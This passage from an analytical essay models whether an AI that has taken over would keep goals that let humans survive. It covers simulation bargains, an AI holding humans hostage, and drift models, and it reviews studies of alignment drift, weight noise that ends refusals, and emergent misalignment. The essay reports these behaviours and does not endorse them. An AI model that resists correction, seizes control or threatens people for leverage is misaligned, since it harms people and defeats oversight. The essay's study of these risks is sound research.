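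Soares had argued that distant trading partners would waste most of their resources because they couldn't tell which doomed civilisations had existed. Matolcsi persuaded him that this argument was wrong while the two were working out the terms of a bet Matolcsi had proposed. For example, the trading partners could wait until evolved life in their own region was about to launch an unaligned AI, and make the offer there. Soares now accepts that the share of aliens who would act on such a bargain is "not vanishingly small", but he thinks this amounts to selling humans to nearby aliens, and he still considers oblivion the most likely outcome. The two sides largely agree on how to judge whether a trade is worthwhile, but nobody can measure the quantities involved.

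### Would either side keep the bargain?

The winners' values might drift too, and they might not keep their promise. A commenter compared them to an adult who, as a child, vowed to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi answered that an adult who had promised a hundred-millionth of the fortune would probably keep the promise. If the AI thought it had only a 50% chance of receiving the planets, a promise of ten would be worth five to it, and it would spare people only if it thought the chance that it was in a simulation was above 1/6, rather than 1/11.

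Drift in the AI is a greater threat to the plan. As the AI settled more galaxies, it would seem less and less likely to be in a simulation, because few simulators would bother to create so large a world. Matolcsi therefore wants it to bind itself early. He admits that the AI would basically have to solve the alignment problem to make a lasting change to its own goals, though it would want to do that anyway before building smarter successors.

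If the AI made the commitment permanent, at least one part of its goals would no longer drift, which contradicts premise 3. If it failed to do so, the commitment would eventually disappear, at a time when the AI had little reason to make it again. A separate guardian machine with fixed instructions might protect Earth while the AI's other goals drifted, but only if the AI never removed it.

### The same reasoning can produce threats

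Anyone with enough resources can try to influence an AI through simulations. A future paperclip maximiser could reward simulated AIs for making paperclips, or run enough simulations of its own past to convince its younger self that it had nothing to gain from sparing people. Matolcsi thinks such rivals would struggle to offer more than humans for Earth, because some humans would give far more than one planet for it, while an AI that values resources linearly would not. But an AI that gives in to every claim about hidden simulators could lose everything to whoever makes the most extravagant claim.

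A proposal is a threat rather than an offer if the AI would have been better off had the other party never acted. Matolcsi wants even the AIs that fail his test to be glad they existed, partly for moral reasons and partly so that the plan doesn't count as a threat. Soares thinks it would still be a threat to an AI that cares about its own experiences and gives every copy of itself equal weight, since the simulations would add many copies with poor prospects. He argues that a sensible AI would ignore the simulations, because nobody would bother to run them if the AI were known to refuse.

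An AI could also hold humans hostage. If powerful agents elsewhere would give resources to keep people alive, the AI could demand more by threatening to hurt those people, and the Redwood Research notes mention this as a route to outcomes worse than death. One commenter on Matolcsi's proposal called acausal trade "potentially really scary" and advised against strong commitments. Matolcsi accepted this and weakened his promise, saying he will support the plan and contribute to it only if no serious new objection has come up by then.

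## Random walks, mean reversion and absorbing states

Premise 3 of the drift argument is that after a takeover nothing pulls the AI's goals towards any particular goals, human-compatible or not. A random walk fits this description, but there are at least two alternatives. With mean reversion, the goals move at random but are continually pulled back towards a fixed point, called the anchor. With absorbing states, they move at random until the AI freezes them. The three models can lead to very different predictions for the same AI with the same starting goals.

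This section uses one example throughout. The AI's goal is a list of 100 numbers, so it is a point in 100 dimensions, and at each step every number changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. The survivable region is a ball centred on the AI's starting goal, with a radius of either 1 (the small region) or 5 (the large region). The large region has 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, times the volume of the small one.

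### Undirected drift

The equation for a random walk in continuous time, also known as Brownian motion, is

dX = σ dW.

X is the AI's goal, dW is a random change that is independent from one moment to the next and equally likely in every direction, and σ sets the size of the changes. After t steps, each of the n numbers has a variance of σ²t, so the goal is typically σ√(nt) from where it started. In the example, this distance is 1 after 100 steps and 10 after 10,000.

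Whether a walk that has left a region ever comes back depends on the number of dimensions. Berglund (2021), in *Long-time dynamics of stochastic differential equations*, proves that in one or two dimensions the walk is certain to return. In three or more dimensions and a space without limits, a walk at distance R from the centre of a ball of radius r will reach the ball with probability

(r/R)^(n−2).

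The proof uses a quantity whose average stays constant while the walk is outside the ball. In three dimensions, this quantity is 1 divided by the distance from the centre. Suppose the ball has a radius of 1, and the walk starts at distance 10 and stops when it reaches either the ball or a much larger sphere of radius 1,000. The quantity starts at 0.1 and ends at 1 if the walk reaches the ball or at 0.001 if it reaches the outer sphere. If p is the chance of reaching the ball, then p + 0.001(1 − p) = 0.1, so p is about 9.9%. As the outer sphere's radius grows, p approaches 10%, which is the formula's answer.

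From the same relative distance, R = 10r, the chance of return is 1 in 1,000 in five dimensions, 1 in 100 million in ten and 10⁻⁹⁸ in a hundred. In 100 dimensions, even a walk that is only 10% further from the centre than the edge of the ball has a chance of about 1 in 11,000 of ever getting back. The formula does not depend on the step size, σ, so slower drift would delay a return or an escape without changing the odds.

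If goal space is bounded, the walk does come back. *Uniform Ergodicity for Brownian Motion in a Bounded Convex Set* (2018) considers a walk that bounces off the boundary of a bounded space with no dents or holes. Wherever the walk starts, its position settles into a uniform distribution, so its long-run share of time in any region equals that region's share of the volume. The one-in-a-billion figure at the start of the drift argument is based on the assumption that time is proportional to volume in this way.

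The wait can be extremely long. *First-passage times for random walks in bounded domains* gives a formula for three dimensions in which the average time to find a small ball is roughly proportional to the volume of the space divided by the ball's radius, so halving the radius doubles the wait. In 100 dimensions, halving the radius multiplies the wait by 2⁹⁸. If goal space is a ball of radius 10 and the AI has drifted well away from the small region at its centre, it needs about 2 × 10¹⁰⁰ steps on average to find the region again. An AI that took a trillion steps a second for 100 trillion years would take about 3 × 10³³ steps.

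### When the target is not a ball

These figures depend heavily on the shape of the target. Suppose human survival depends on only two of the 100 numbers. The other 98 can then take any value without affecting survival, so the walk is in effect two-dimensional and is certain to return to the target. The relevant dimensions are those that affect survival, and there could be far fewer of them than there are dimensions in the goal.

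The extreme case is an AI that spares people whenever its weight on their welfare is above zero. That weight follows a one-dimensional walk, so if it falls below zero it is certain to become positive again, although the average wait is infinite because very long waits are fairly common. Periods when the AI spares people and periods when it doesn't would both last a long time. Under the arcsine law, whose proof Berglund sets as an exercise, a one-dimensional walk starting at zero has about a 20% chance of spending less than a tenth of its time above zero, and the same chance of spending more than nine tenths there.

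A ball is also a poor shape for a set of reward functions. A set that contains a reward function R should also contain 1000R, which expresses the same preferences but could be far outside the ball. The right shape is a cone that widens from the origin. A random walk eventually enters every such cone, even in an unlimited space, but it takes longer the farther out it is, because a step of fixed size changes its direction from the origin less. The claim that a drifting AI would never come back is therefore true of balls in an unlimited space of three or more dimensions, but not of goals in general. In most other cases, the AI would instead take too long to come back.

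### Extinction as an absorbing state

If an AI's goals drifted away from ones that let humans survive, a later return would usually come too late. Extinction is close to being an absorbing state, which is a state that a process never leaves once it has entered. An AI that had kept brain scans might revive people if its goals later changed in their favour, but otherwise nobody would be left to help. People therefore need the AI's goals to stay inside the survivable region the whole time.

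Sharing human values is different in this respect, because a good future need not contain humans. An AI that wiped out humanity and came to share human values a billion years later could still do a great deal of good with the remaining resources. The value of the far future therefore depends on the chance that the AI returns to human values, while human survival depends on how long it takes the AI to first leave the set of goals that let humans survive.

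That time has a simple formula. Each step adds nσ² to the squared distance from the centre on average, and the squared distance is r² when the walk reaches the edge, so starting from the centre the mean exit time is

r²/(nσ²).

In the example, the AI leaves the small region after about 100 steps and the large one after about 2,500. The large region has 10⁷⁰ times the volume of the small one but protects people for only 25 times as long. If the survivable region were a thousand times the size of the shared-values region, and both were balls around the starting goal, the AI would take only about 15% longer to leave the survivable region.

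Starting the walk at the centre also makes it take longer to leave the region. Berglund's formula gives an average exit time of (r² − d²)/(nσ²) steps for a walk that starts at distance d from the centre. Nearly all the volume of a ball in 100 dimensions is close to its surface, so an AI whose starting goal is a random point in the large region would leave it after about 50 steps on average, instead of 2,500. An AI whose goals let people live only by a narrow margin would also start near the surface.

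People would have much more time if the survivable region had a flat boundary. Suppose the boundary is at distance 1 from the starting goal, and every goal on the starting side is survivable. Only movement towards the boundary is dangerous, and the 99 other directions are harmless. The AI then has a 68% chance of staying on the survivable side for 10,000 steps, and an 8% chance of staying there for a million. It would leave the small ball, whose surface is also at distance 1, after about 100 steps.

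Drift remains dangerous even when a high share of goals is survivable. Suppose half of all goals let people live, as in the island example, and the AI drifts long enough for its goal to be thoroughly scrambled ten times. The chance that all ten resulting goals let people live is about 1 in 1,000. If 99.9% of goals were survivable, people would have about a 37% chance of lasting through 1,000 such changes, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting through 10,000. If the space of goals is bounded and the walk continues forever, it is certain to reach any region of deadly goals, however small.

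These calculations assume that people die as soon as the AI's goal becomes deadly. Killing everyone might take months, so if the goal changed noticeably every day, a brief period with a deadly goal might do limited harm. But under premise 4, the AI effectively pursues whatever goal it has at the time, and a single decision, such as releasing an engineered virus, might be enough to kill everyone.

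### A pull towards an anchor

The standard model of mean reversion is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, whose equation is

dX = −κ(X − μ)dt + σ dW.

The first term pulls the goal towards the anchor μ, and the pull gets stronger as the goal moves further away. The constant κ is the fraction of the remaining gap that the pull closes at each step. The second term is the random walk from before. *The Mathematics of Modeling the Future* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) gives the solution in one dimension. If the goal starts at x, then after t steps its mean is μ + (x − μ)e^(−κt) and its variance is (σ²/2κ)(1 − e^(−2κt)).

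Both exponential terms fade with time, so the starting point eventually has no influence and the goal is scattered around μ with a variance of σ²/2κ in each dimension. In an unlimited random walk, the variance would keep growing. With a pull of 0.1% per step (κ = 0.001), half of the original gap is gone after about 700 steps, and the goal in the example settles at a typical distance of about 2.2 from the anchor.

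If the anchor is at the centre of the survivable region, the time the AI takes to leave depends heavily on the region's size. The small region has a radius of 1, which is less than 2.2, so the AI leaves it after about 110 steps, hardly later than it would with no pull. The large region has a radius of 5. Leaving it would take a long run of steps mostly against the pull, which is so unlikely that the AI would need more than 10⁵⁰ steps on average.

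A stronger pull would protect people even in the small region. With a pull of 0.5% per step, the AI spends about half its time outside the region. At 1%, it stays inside for well over 100 million steps on average. Berglund explains that the change is so abrupt because the exit time grows exponentially when the noise is weak compared with the pull. For a one-dimensional process with κ = 1, the average time to get a distance h from the anchor is roughly e^(h²/σ²). If h²/σ² is 5, the time is about 150. Halving the noise raises the exponent to 20 and the time to nearly 500 million.

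If the anchor μ is at distance 10 from the starting goal and the pull is again 0.1%, the AI leaves both regions sooner than it would under a random walk. It leaves the small region after about 65 steps and the large one after about 620, and then stays near the anchor. The prediction of mean reversion therefore depends almost entirely on where μ is, which the equation does not specify.

### Where a pull might come from

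Competition among AIs could favour goals that lead an AI to gather resources and copy itself. Human-written training text could pull a language model towards the opinions and characters it learned from that text.

Some evidence suggests that drift in present systems has a direction. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy more readily than they abandoned those values. The behaviour of language models in long conversations can also settle around a steady level. But the coding agents were responding to pressure in their surroundings, and these tendencies might not persist after a takeover, when a dominant AI might have no rivals, no users and no further training on human text.

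Undirected drift can also be mean-reverting. In the example with twenty resources, one AI picks a resource at random at each step and adds it to the list, or removes it if it is already there. This process favors no particular list, but the length tends toward ten because far more lists have about ten resources than have almost none or almost all of them. When the list has 16 resources, the AI removes one 80% of the time and adds one 20% of the time, so the length falls by 0.6 on average. At any length, each step closes an average of a tenth of the gap between the length and ten.

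Premise 3 can therefore be true of goals but false of their properties. An AI that began by wanting very little would drift towards wanting about half of everything, even though the drift favoured no particular goal. If people needed ten particular resources, that would endanger them. If most goals in the space were harmless, the same process would move a dangerous AI towards harmless ones.

### Goals that freeze

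An AI may also stop the drift itself. Before Bostrom, Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all systems that behave like rational economic agents will protect their utility functions from modification. A page on his website, *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the example of a chess robot that would resist being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

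Omohundro's exceptions to goal preservation mostly involve an agent in a weak position. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. A defeated military system might agree to a change that kept some of its original goals to avoid destruction. A criminal system might agree to rehabilitation. A dominant AI would rarely face such pressures, because nobody on Earth could outbid, defeat or punish it, so takeover strengthens the case for goal preservation.

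This puts premise 4 of the drift argument in tension with premise 3. Under premise 4, the AI stays coherent and capable. Such an AI has a strong reason to stop its goals from drifting, and more capability should make it better at doing so. The premises are compatible only if the AI can run the world but can't control changes in its own goals.

Such a combination is possible, at least for a while. A computer can keep many copies of a file and correct any that change. If an AI's goals were a separate file, this would preserve them. But a neural network's goals may be mixed up with everything else it has learned. Keeping the weights exactly the same would then also prevent the AI from learning, and a smarter successor might interpret the old goals differently. Drift could continue until the AI had solved its own version of the alignment problem.

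How far its goals move before then decides the outcome. To model this, suppose the AI's goal follows a random walk, but has a chance λ of freezing permanently at each step. If T is the time at which the walk would leave the survivable region, the chance that the goal freezes first is

1 − E[e^(−λT)],

where E means the average over all possible walks. In many dimensions T is nearly always close to its mean, so for a start at the centre this is roughly 1 − e^(−λr²/(nσ²)) unless freezing is very fast. For the small region, which the AI would leave after about 100 steps, people have these chances:

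| Average time until the goal freezes | Chance that it freezes inside the small region |
|---|---|
| 10 steps | over 99.9% |
| 100 steps | 63% |
| 1,000 steps | 10% |
| 10,000 steps | 1% |

Early freezing preserves bad goals as well as good ones. *Heating up decision boundaries* (2021), a paper on machine-learning classifiers, notes that a random walk that is too short may have almost no chance of hitting even a large object nearby. An AI that starts just outside the shared-values region and soon freezes its goals will therefore probably stay outside permanently.

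Some goals may also be more likely to freeze than others. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to protect that goal, whereas one that wants to learn what is good may leave its goals open to revision. Suppose a drifting AI spends equal time with each kind of goal and moves between them quickly. If its goal has a 10% chance of freezing per step when it is the first kind and 0.1% when it is the second, it will end up with the first kind about 99% of the time, even though the drift itself favors neither.

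### Predictions for a small and a large region

The table applies the three models to the example of 100 dimensions. The mean-reversion model uses a pull of 0.1% per step. The second row is for a goal space of radius 10, and all the other figures are for an AI that starts at the centre of the region.

| Model | Small region (radius 1) | Large region (radius 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk: time until the AI leaves | about 100 steps | about 2,500 steps |
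| Random walk in a bounded space: long-run share of time inside | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Mean reversion, anchor at the centre: time until the AI leaves | about 110 steps | more than 10⁵⁰ steps |
| Mean reversion, anchor at distance 10: time until the AI leaves | about 65 steps | about 620 steps |
| Freezing after 1,000 steps on average: chance of freezing before the AI leaves | 10% | 91% |

If AI values keep drifting in a pure random walk, everyone eventually dies, and a vastly larger survivable region only delays this. So even if goals that let people live are far more common than goals that share human values, this gives people little protection from endless undirected drift. A large survivable region helps much more if the drift stops or has a well-placed anchor, because it then makes survival probable when extinction otherwise would be.

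The number of steps is the least certain quantity in this analysis. No one knows whether a step corresponds to a second or a million years of an AI's existence. If drift were slow enough, humans could survive for as long as the Earth does before the AI's goals moved far, even under a pure random walk.

### The alignment drift hypothesis

The published hypothesis closest to premise 3 concerns AIs that developers still control. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) define the alignment drift hypothesis as the claim that an initially aligned AI will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment by fixed and unreliable measures. Their example is Agent-0, an AI with a long-term memory, whose outlook changes as it works. It sometimes revises its values after thinking about moral philosophy,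 and sometimes notices that its attitude to something, such as democracy, has changed for reasons it doesn't know.

Their argument for the hypothesis is an analogy with entropy. A warm pot in a cold room is a very specific arrangement of heat, and the random motion of molecules spreads the heat out until the arrangement is gone. An aligned AI is also a very specific arrangement, so random changes to its weights or memory might make it misaligned. Developers can keep correcting the AI, just as a burner can keep the pot warm until the gas runs out, but perhaps not forever.

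Clymer and colleagues then object that the analogy proves too much. Developers would correct any misalignment they noticed, so the AI would have to drift into a kind that stayed hidden. Covert misalignment is a very specific arrangement too, and the same reasoning would predict drift away from it. To explain why drift should go only one way, they turn to a counting argument with three claims:

1. The regions of covert misalignment are much larger in total than the regions of alignment, measured in the space of a network's weights.
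2. A path connects the two kinds of region without passing through networks that do badly in training.
3. After many training steps, an AI is more likely to end up in a larger region, wherever it started.

They know of no experiment that has tested these claims.

The objection is much weaker after a takeover. Nobody is left to correct the AI, so the random walk can lead to any misaligned goal, even if the AI doesn't hide its misalignment. The walk can also pass through networks that would do badly in the developers' training, as long as the AI remains capable. The argument still requires a comparison of how many goals are of each kind, but for human survival the relevant kinds are deadly and survivable goals instead of misaligned and aligned ones.

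Clymer and colleagues also simulated a population of 10,000 AI agents. All of them start out aligned, and each has its own probability of becoming misaligned at each step. Some agents would be visibly misaligned if they changed, and others would not. Developers replace the visibly misaligned agents with aligned ones, whose characteristics come from the current population.

Alignment in this population falls with the logarithm of time, so it drops about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. This happens because agents that drift quickly are soon caught, leaving those that drift slowly. After 20 steps, most of the remaining agents take more than 20 steps to drift. But if very few agents in the starting population drift slowly, a lot of hidden misalignment builds up before the decline levels off.

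A single dominant AI would not benefit from this selection. If it had a fixed 1% chance of becoming misaligned at each step, it would have a 37% chance of still being aligned after 100 steps and a 0.004% chance after 1,000. It could run many copies of itself and delete those that drifted, which would slow its drift in the same way. But the copies would stay close to the AI's goals, which would help people only if those goals already let them live.

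Clymer and colleagues also ran a small experiment to see whether a language model drifts when training neither rewards nor punishes alignment. They trained LLaMA-3-70B-instruct, which rarely chose illegal ways of gaining power, on a neutral set of instructions and answers. They then gave it dilemmas between obeying the law and preserving itself. In one, a company lobbying against a law requiring off-switches for AI asks the model for technical arguments. The model can either give an honest assessment or exaggerate the difficulties to protect its own freedom.

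LLaMA drifted very little. GPT-4o-mini drifted more, but its misalignment rose and then fell, which doesn't fit the hypothesis of a steady decline in alignment. Clymer and colleagues could not explain the difference and call the results inconclusive. A pull towards an anchor might produce a rise followed by a fall, but so could noise.

Other evidence counts against the hypothesis for present systems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that its developers did not train to be honest or harmless, should have been especially prone to misalignment, yet its written reasoning appears mostly benign. Clymer and colleagues add that most of the misalignment they have seen resembles either a character from the training data or behaviour that training rewarded, rather than a goal the model arrived at by chance. One reader of their post argued that damage to a model's fine-tuning would by default move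 its behaviour back towards that of the base model, which has only been trained to predict text. In that case, drift would be mean reversion towards the base model.

Clymer and colleagues guess that the hypothesis will turn out to be either "inaccurate, or unproblematic". It would be inaccurate if misaligned regions were not much larger than aligned ones, or if no easy path connected them. It would be unproblematic if drift were slow enough for developers to keep improving their corrections. They point out that many people keep roughly the same values for a decade or more, and that AIs could do more and more of the work of preventing drift. They leave open whether the hypothesis will fit more powerful systems better. Their reasons for optimism that rely on developers' corrections would no longer apply after a takeover, but the evidence about what misalignment looks like in present models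 would still be relevant to where a drifting AI's goals might go.

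## Whether random changes to a network's weights give it new goals

The drift models so far change the goal directly, as if an AI stored it as a list of randomly changing numbers. In a neural network, random changes would alter the weights, and the AI's goal would change only if the new weights made it pursue something else. Premise 4 requires the AI to stay coherent and capable while this happens. But random changes might leave its behaviour the same, or damage it so badly that it no longer pursues anything. Researchers have tested this on language models by adding random noise to the weights.

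### Basins in weight space

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added a random number to each weight of several open models. The numbers came from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so a larger σ means stronger noise. They then tested the models on general knowledge, school mathematics, programming and refusal of harmful requests, marking each answer right or wrong.

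The scores hardly changed until the noise reached a certain strength, then fell sharply. Chen and colleagues call the region where scores hold steady a basin. For Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, the programming score was 0.88 without noise, 0.80 at σ = 0.003, 0.54 at σ = 0.0045 and zero at σ = 0.006.

A space of seven billion dimensions has too many directions to test them all, but a random sample puts a statistical limit on how many behave differently. Chen and colleagues used such a sample to conclude with 99% confidence that over 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety behaviour completely intact at σ = 0.01. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures, because they describe the raw safety scores as constant only up to σ = 0.001, and the programming score is already zero at 0.006. The basin's existence is therefore better established than its width, which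 they take to be 0.003 in most of their calculations.

Larger models have wider basins. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights barely has one, while the 32-billion version's basin is nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion version's. But every model Chen and colleagues tested also fails almost at once when its weights move in certain directions. When they searched for the most damaging direction, a short move along it destroyed every ability they measured.

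Near-orthogonality explains how a model can tolerate large random changes to its weights but be altered by much smaller changes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Noise of σ = 0.003 moves Qwen2.5-7B's weights a total distance of about 251 (0.003 times the square root of seven billion), but typically only about 0.003 along any one direction chosen in advance. Fine-tuning concentrates its movement. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, its weights moved by only 0.071, but that is more than 20 times as far as the noise would typically move them in that direction. The training that turned the base model into an assistant moved the weights by about 26, just over a tenth of the distance that random noise can move them with little visible effect.

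A random walk in the weights would therefore change little for a long time and then wreck the model, without ever pushing it towards a particular goal. If each step changed every weight by about a millionth, the noise would build up to σ = 0.003 after nine million steps.

However, some changes inside the basin could go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues found that the wording of answers often changed there even when the final answer stayed right. When they measured the probabilities the model gave to answers, instead of marking answers right or wrong, performance declined smoothly with no flat region. Something that no benchmark measures, such as what a model would do with great power, might start to change slowly well before the scores fall.

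### Fluent models that stop refusing

Noise sometimes leaves a model neither intact nor broken. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a basin for refusals in four open models with seven or eight billion weights. They also moved one of these models, LLaMA2-7B-chat, along a random line through weight space and compared its answers at five points. The requests included a simple sum about a company's spending and a tutorial on creating and distributing viruses.

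The original model got the sum right and refused to write the tutorial. After its weights moved in one direction by a quarter of their size, the model still got the sum right, in fluent English, but began to write the tutorial. After they moved equally far in the opposite direction, it refused to write the tutorial but wrongly said the sum was unclear. Moving the weights twice as far in either direction made it produce gibberish.

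The model that began the tutorial is a small counterexample to the idea that random noise must destroy competence before it changes anything else. But the model seems to have stopped refusing requests without gaining a new goal. Its tutorial started by advising the reader to identify the needs of the person or organisation they were trying to help, which reads like an assistant's writing and gives no sign that the model wanted to spread viruses.

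Peng and colleagues' measure of safety also makes the edge of the basin harder to interpret. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so gibberish would count as harmful too. But they found a similar basin when another language model judged the answers, and the tested model's text stayed fluent over much of the range in which it had stopped refusing.

### The neural-thickets dispute

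*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, March 2026) suggested that random noise could also make models better at particular tasks. The researchers created random variants of Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, and measured what share beat the original on a given task. That share rose with model size. Most of the improved variants were specialists, so noise that helped with mathematics might hurt in chemistry. Gan and Isola call the dense set of specialists around a large model a thicket.

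A training method based on this finding creates up to 5,000 random variants of a network, keeps the 50 that do best on some practice questions and answers each new question by a vote among them. On most tasks, it matched or beat standard methods that adjust the weights over hundreds of steps.

Such a thicket would matter for the drift argument if the variants had different goals. Gan and Isola suggest that there may be "thickets of personalities", but they did not measure any. Some of the differences they measured were superficial. When a model with three billion weights was tested on a set of school mathematics problems, 19.0 percentage points of the final score came from putting answers in the expected format, and 12.3 came from solving problems that the original model had got wrong.

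A small experiment in the same paper indicates where the variety comes from. Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue curves, then added noise to its weights and had it continue a straight line. A network trained on waves, lines and several other shapes produced many different continuations, which resembled those shapes. A network trained only on lines continued the line almost perfectly, and noise added little variety. Noise had almost no effect on an untrained network. If goals behave the same way, random changes would bring out goals that resemble something in the training data, rather than goals from across the whole range of possible goals.

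In October 2026, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced the gains in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, but questioned whether they had anything to do with weights. They left the model unchanged and altered only its output. A language model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and each of their variants added its own fixed set of random bonuses and penalties to these scores. One variant might slightly favour "therefore" in every answer and another might avoid it. They then chose the best variants and had them vote, as before.

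On a set of 500 mathematics problems, this raised the score of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, from 63.3% to 81.3%. The same number of variants with noise in their weights reached 74.7%. In a larger comparison of the two methods, Dufour and colleagues found no significant difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each method did better in three of the other six. They conclude that most of the gain comes from varying the answers, selecting good variants and taking a vote.

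Dufour and colleagues also found that weak noise in the weights acts much like noise in the output. A simple calculation of the noise's effect on the output scores correctly predicted about 90% of the changes in the model's preferred next token at σ = 0.001, but only 25% at σ = 0.006, so stronger noise has more complicated effects. They accept that useful specialists might still exist in weight space, especially around models larger than the ones they tested.

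Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer another explanation of thickets. They found that fine-tuning mostly pushes a model's internal signals in the same direction whatever the input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, adding one fixed list of numbers to these signals at each layer raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, while a standard form of fine-tuning raised it to 74.5%. They argue that the abilities were already in the model and needed only a push, which random noise sometimes supplies.

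None of these explanations requires noise to create a new ability, let alone a new goal. Much of the gain also came from choosing the best 50 of 5,000 random variants and having them vote. A drifting AI would be a single random variant, without that selection or voting.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow set of bad examples can change a model's behaviour far more than random changes to its weights of the same size. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect, called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the code seemed to matter more than the code itself.

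In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a version of GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model by rewarding it for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, so they suspect that the training drew on a representation of a misaligned character that the model already had. One of these models wrote in its reasoning that it had a "bad boy persona".

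To look for such a representation, they compared GPT-4o's internal signals before and after fine-tuning. They found several directions in the signals that correspond to unpleasant characters, the most influential of which they call the toxic persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed their misalignment. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples also restored its alignment.

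Emergent misalignment is closer to what premise 4 requires than random noise is, because the model stays competent. Chen and colleagues shifted Qwen2.5-7B's weights in the direction that training on insecure code moves them, and separately in the direction that training on secure code does. The model lost its safety behaviour much sooner in the insecure direction, but its general knowledge lasted about equally well in both.

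### Blocking the persona

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026) tested whether emergent misalignment depends on such a representation. Nadaf worked with one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and looked for the representation before doing any harmful fine-tuning. He gave the model the same answer twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. Because the words of the answer were identical, any difference in the model's internal signals had to come from the description of the speaker.

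Nadaf repeated this for several descriptions in each of four subject areas and, for each area, kept the four main directions of difference, which define a subspace of the 5,120-dimensional space. The subspaces for the four areas overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would, so the model seems to represent a reckless speaker in much the same way whatever the subject.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the persona subspace from its internal signals at every step. None of the model's answers to a broad set of questions were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the removal. Removing a random subspace with the same number of independent directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while adding a random direction of the same strength had no effect.

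The result has important limits. Blocking the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the block may have removed its ability to play any bad character. The random subspace had the same rank as the persona subspace but may have carried much less of the model's internal activity, and Nadaf did not control for that. Preventing the weight updates from writing to the subspace made no difference, and blocking it only after fine-tuning removed about a third of the misalignment. It is unclear whether the subspace came from the original training on text or from the later training that made the model an assistant.

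Nadaf also compared random and structured changes to the weights by measuring the cosine between each change and the direction that would most increase the model's preference for misaligned answers. The cosine was about 0.02 for the first step of training on insecure code and about 0.000003 for a random step. It was slightly higher for harmless conversation than for insecure code, so a cosine this large does not require bad intent in the text. Training on any real text moves the model along directions that affect its character, whereas random noise causes almost no movement along them.

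A random change would therefore have to be about 6,600 times as long as a training step to shift this preference as much. One ordinary fine-tuning run that Chen and colleagues measured moved the weights by about 3, so a random change with the same effect would have to move them by roughly 20,000. Their basin has a radius of about 251, so the model would break long before that. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different models and the effect of a step may not grow in proportion to its length.

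### How robust is emergent misalignment?

Several papers from 2026 question how well researchers understand the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that most studies report a single rate of misaligned answers, which depends on the questions, the model that grades the answers and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. Models with nearly the same overall rate often had very different mixtures of these behaviours. But models fine-tuned on good answers to the same questions showed almost no misalignment, which is evidence that the effect is real.

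The speed of recovery may partly reflect how researchers prepared their data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on bad and good financial advice. Just 40 good examples seemed enough to realign it, and it then stayed aligned through another round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and bad advice could misalign the model again.

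The effect is also weak or absent in some models. Nadaf cites a 2026 paper by Schreiber and Goldstein, who found that it is largely absent in open models. In Nadaf's own training runs, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code. After training on the same code presented as teaching material, which was supposed to be the harmless version, 4.5% to 8.0% were misaligned.

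These doubts are about how large, consistent and reversible emergent misalignment is. They do little to weaken the contrast between random and structured change, because no one has shown that random noise produces a comparable shift in character.

### From refusals and skills to goals

These experiments count against the simplest version of the drift argument, in which random changes to an AI's weights take it from one coherent goal to another. None of them showed random noise giving a model a new long-term goal. Typically, the model's behaviour stayed the same, its skill rose or fell slightly, it lost a restraint, or it produced gibberish. If an AI's weights followed a random walk, the AI would be more likely to break down than to acquire a series of new goals, and premise 4 would fail.

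But the experiments did not look for new goals. A refusal is a response to one request, and skill at mathematics can serve any goal. Even the toxic persona may be only a way of answering, since a model that recommends robbing a bank in one conversation is not necessarily pursuing any goal in the next. A proper test would add noise to a capable agent's weights, give it long tasks with real choices and check whether it consistently pursued a different goal.

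The models were also small. The largest in the noise experiments had 32 billion weights, and most had fewer than ten billion. It is hard to predict how the results would change in larger models. Wider basins would let a larger model absorb more noise without changing its behaviour, but if thickets are real, a larger model would also have more varied neighbours.

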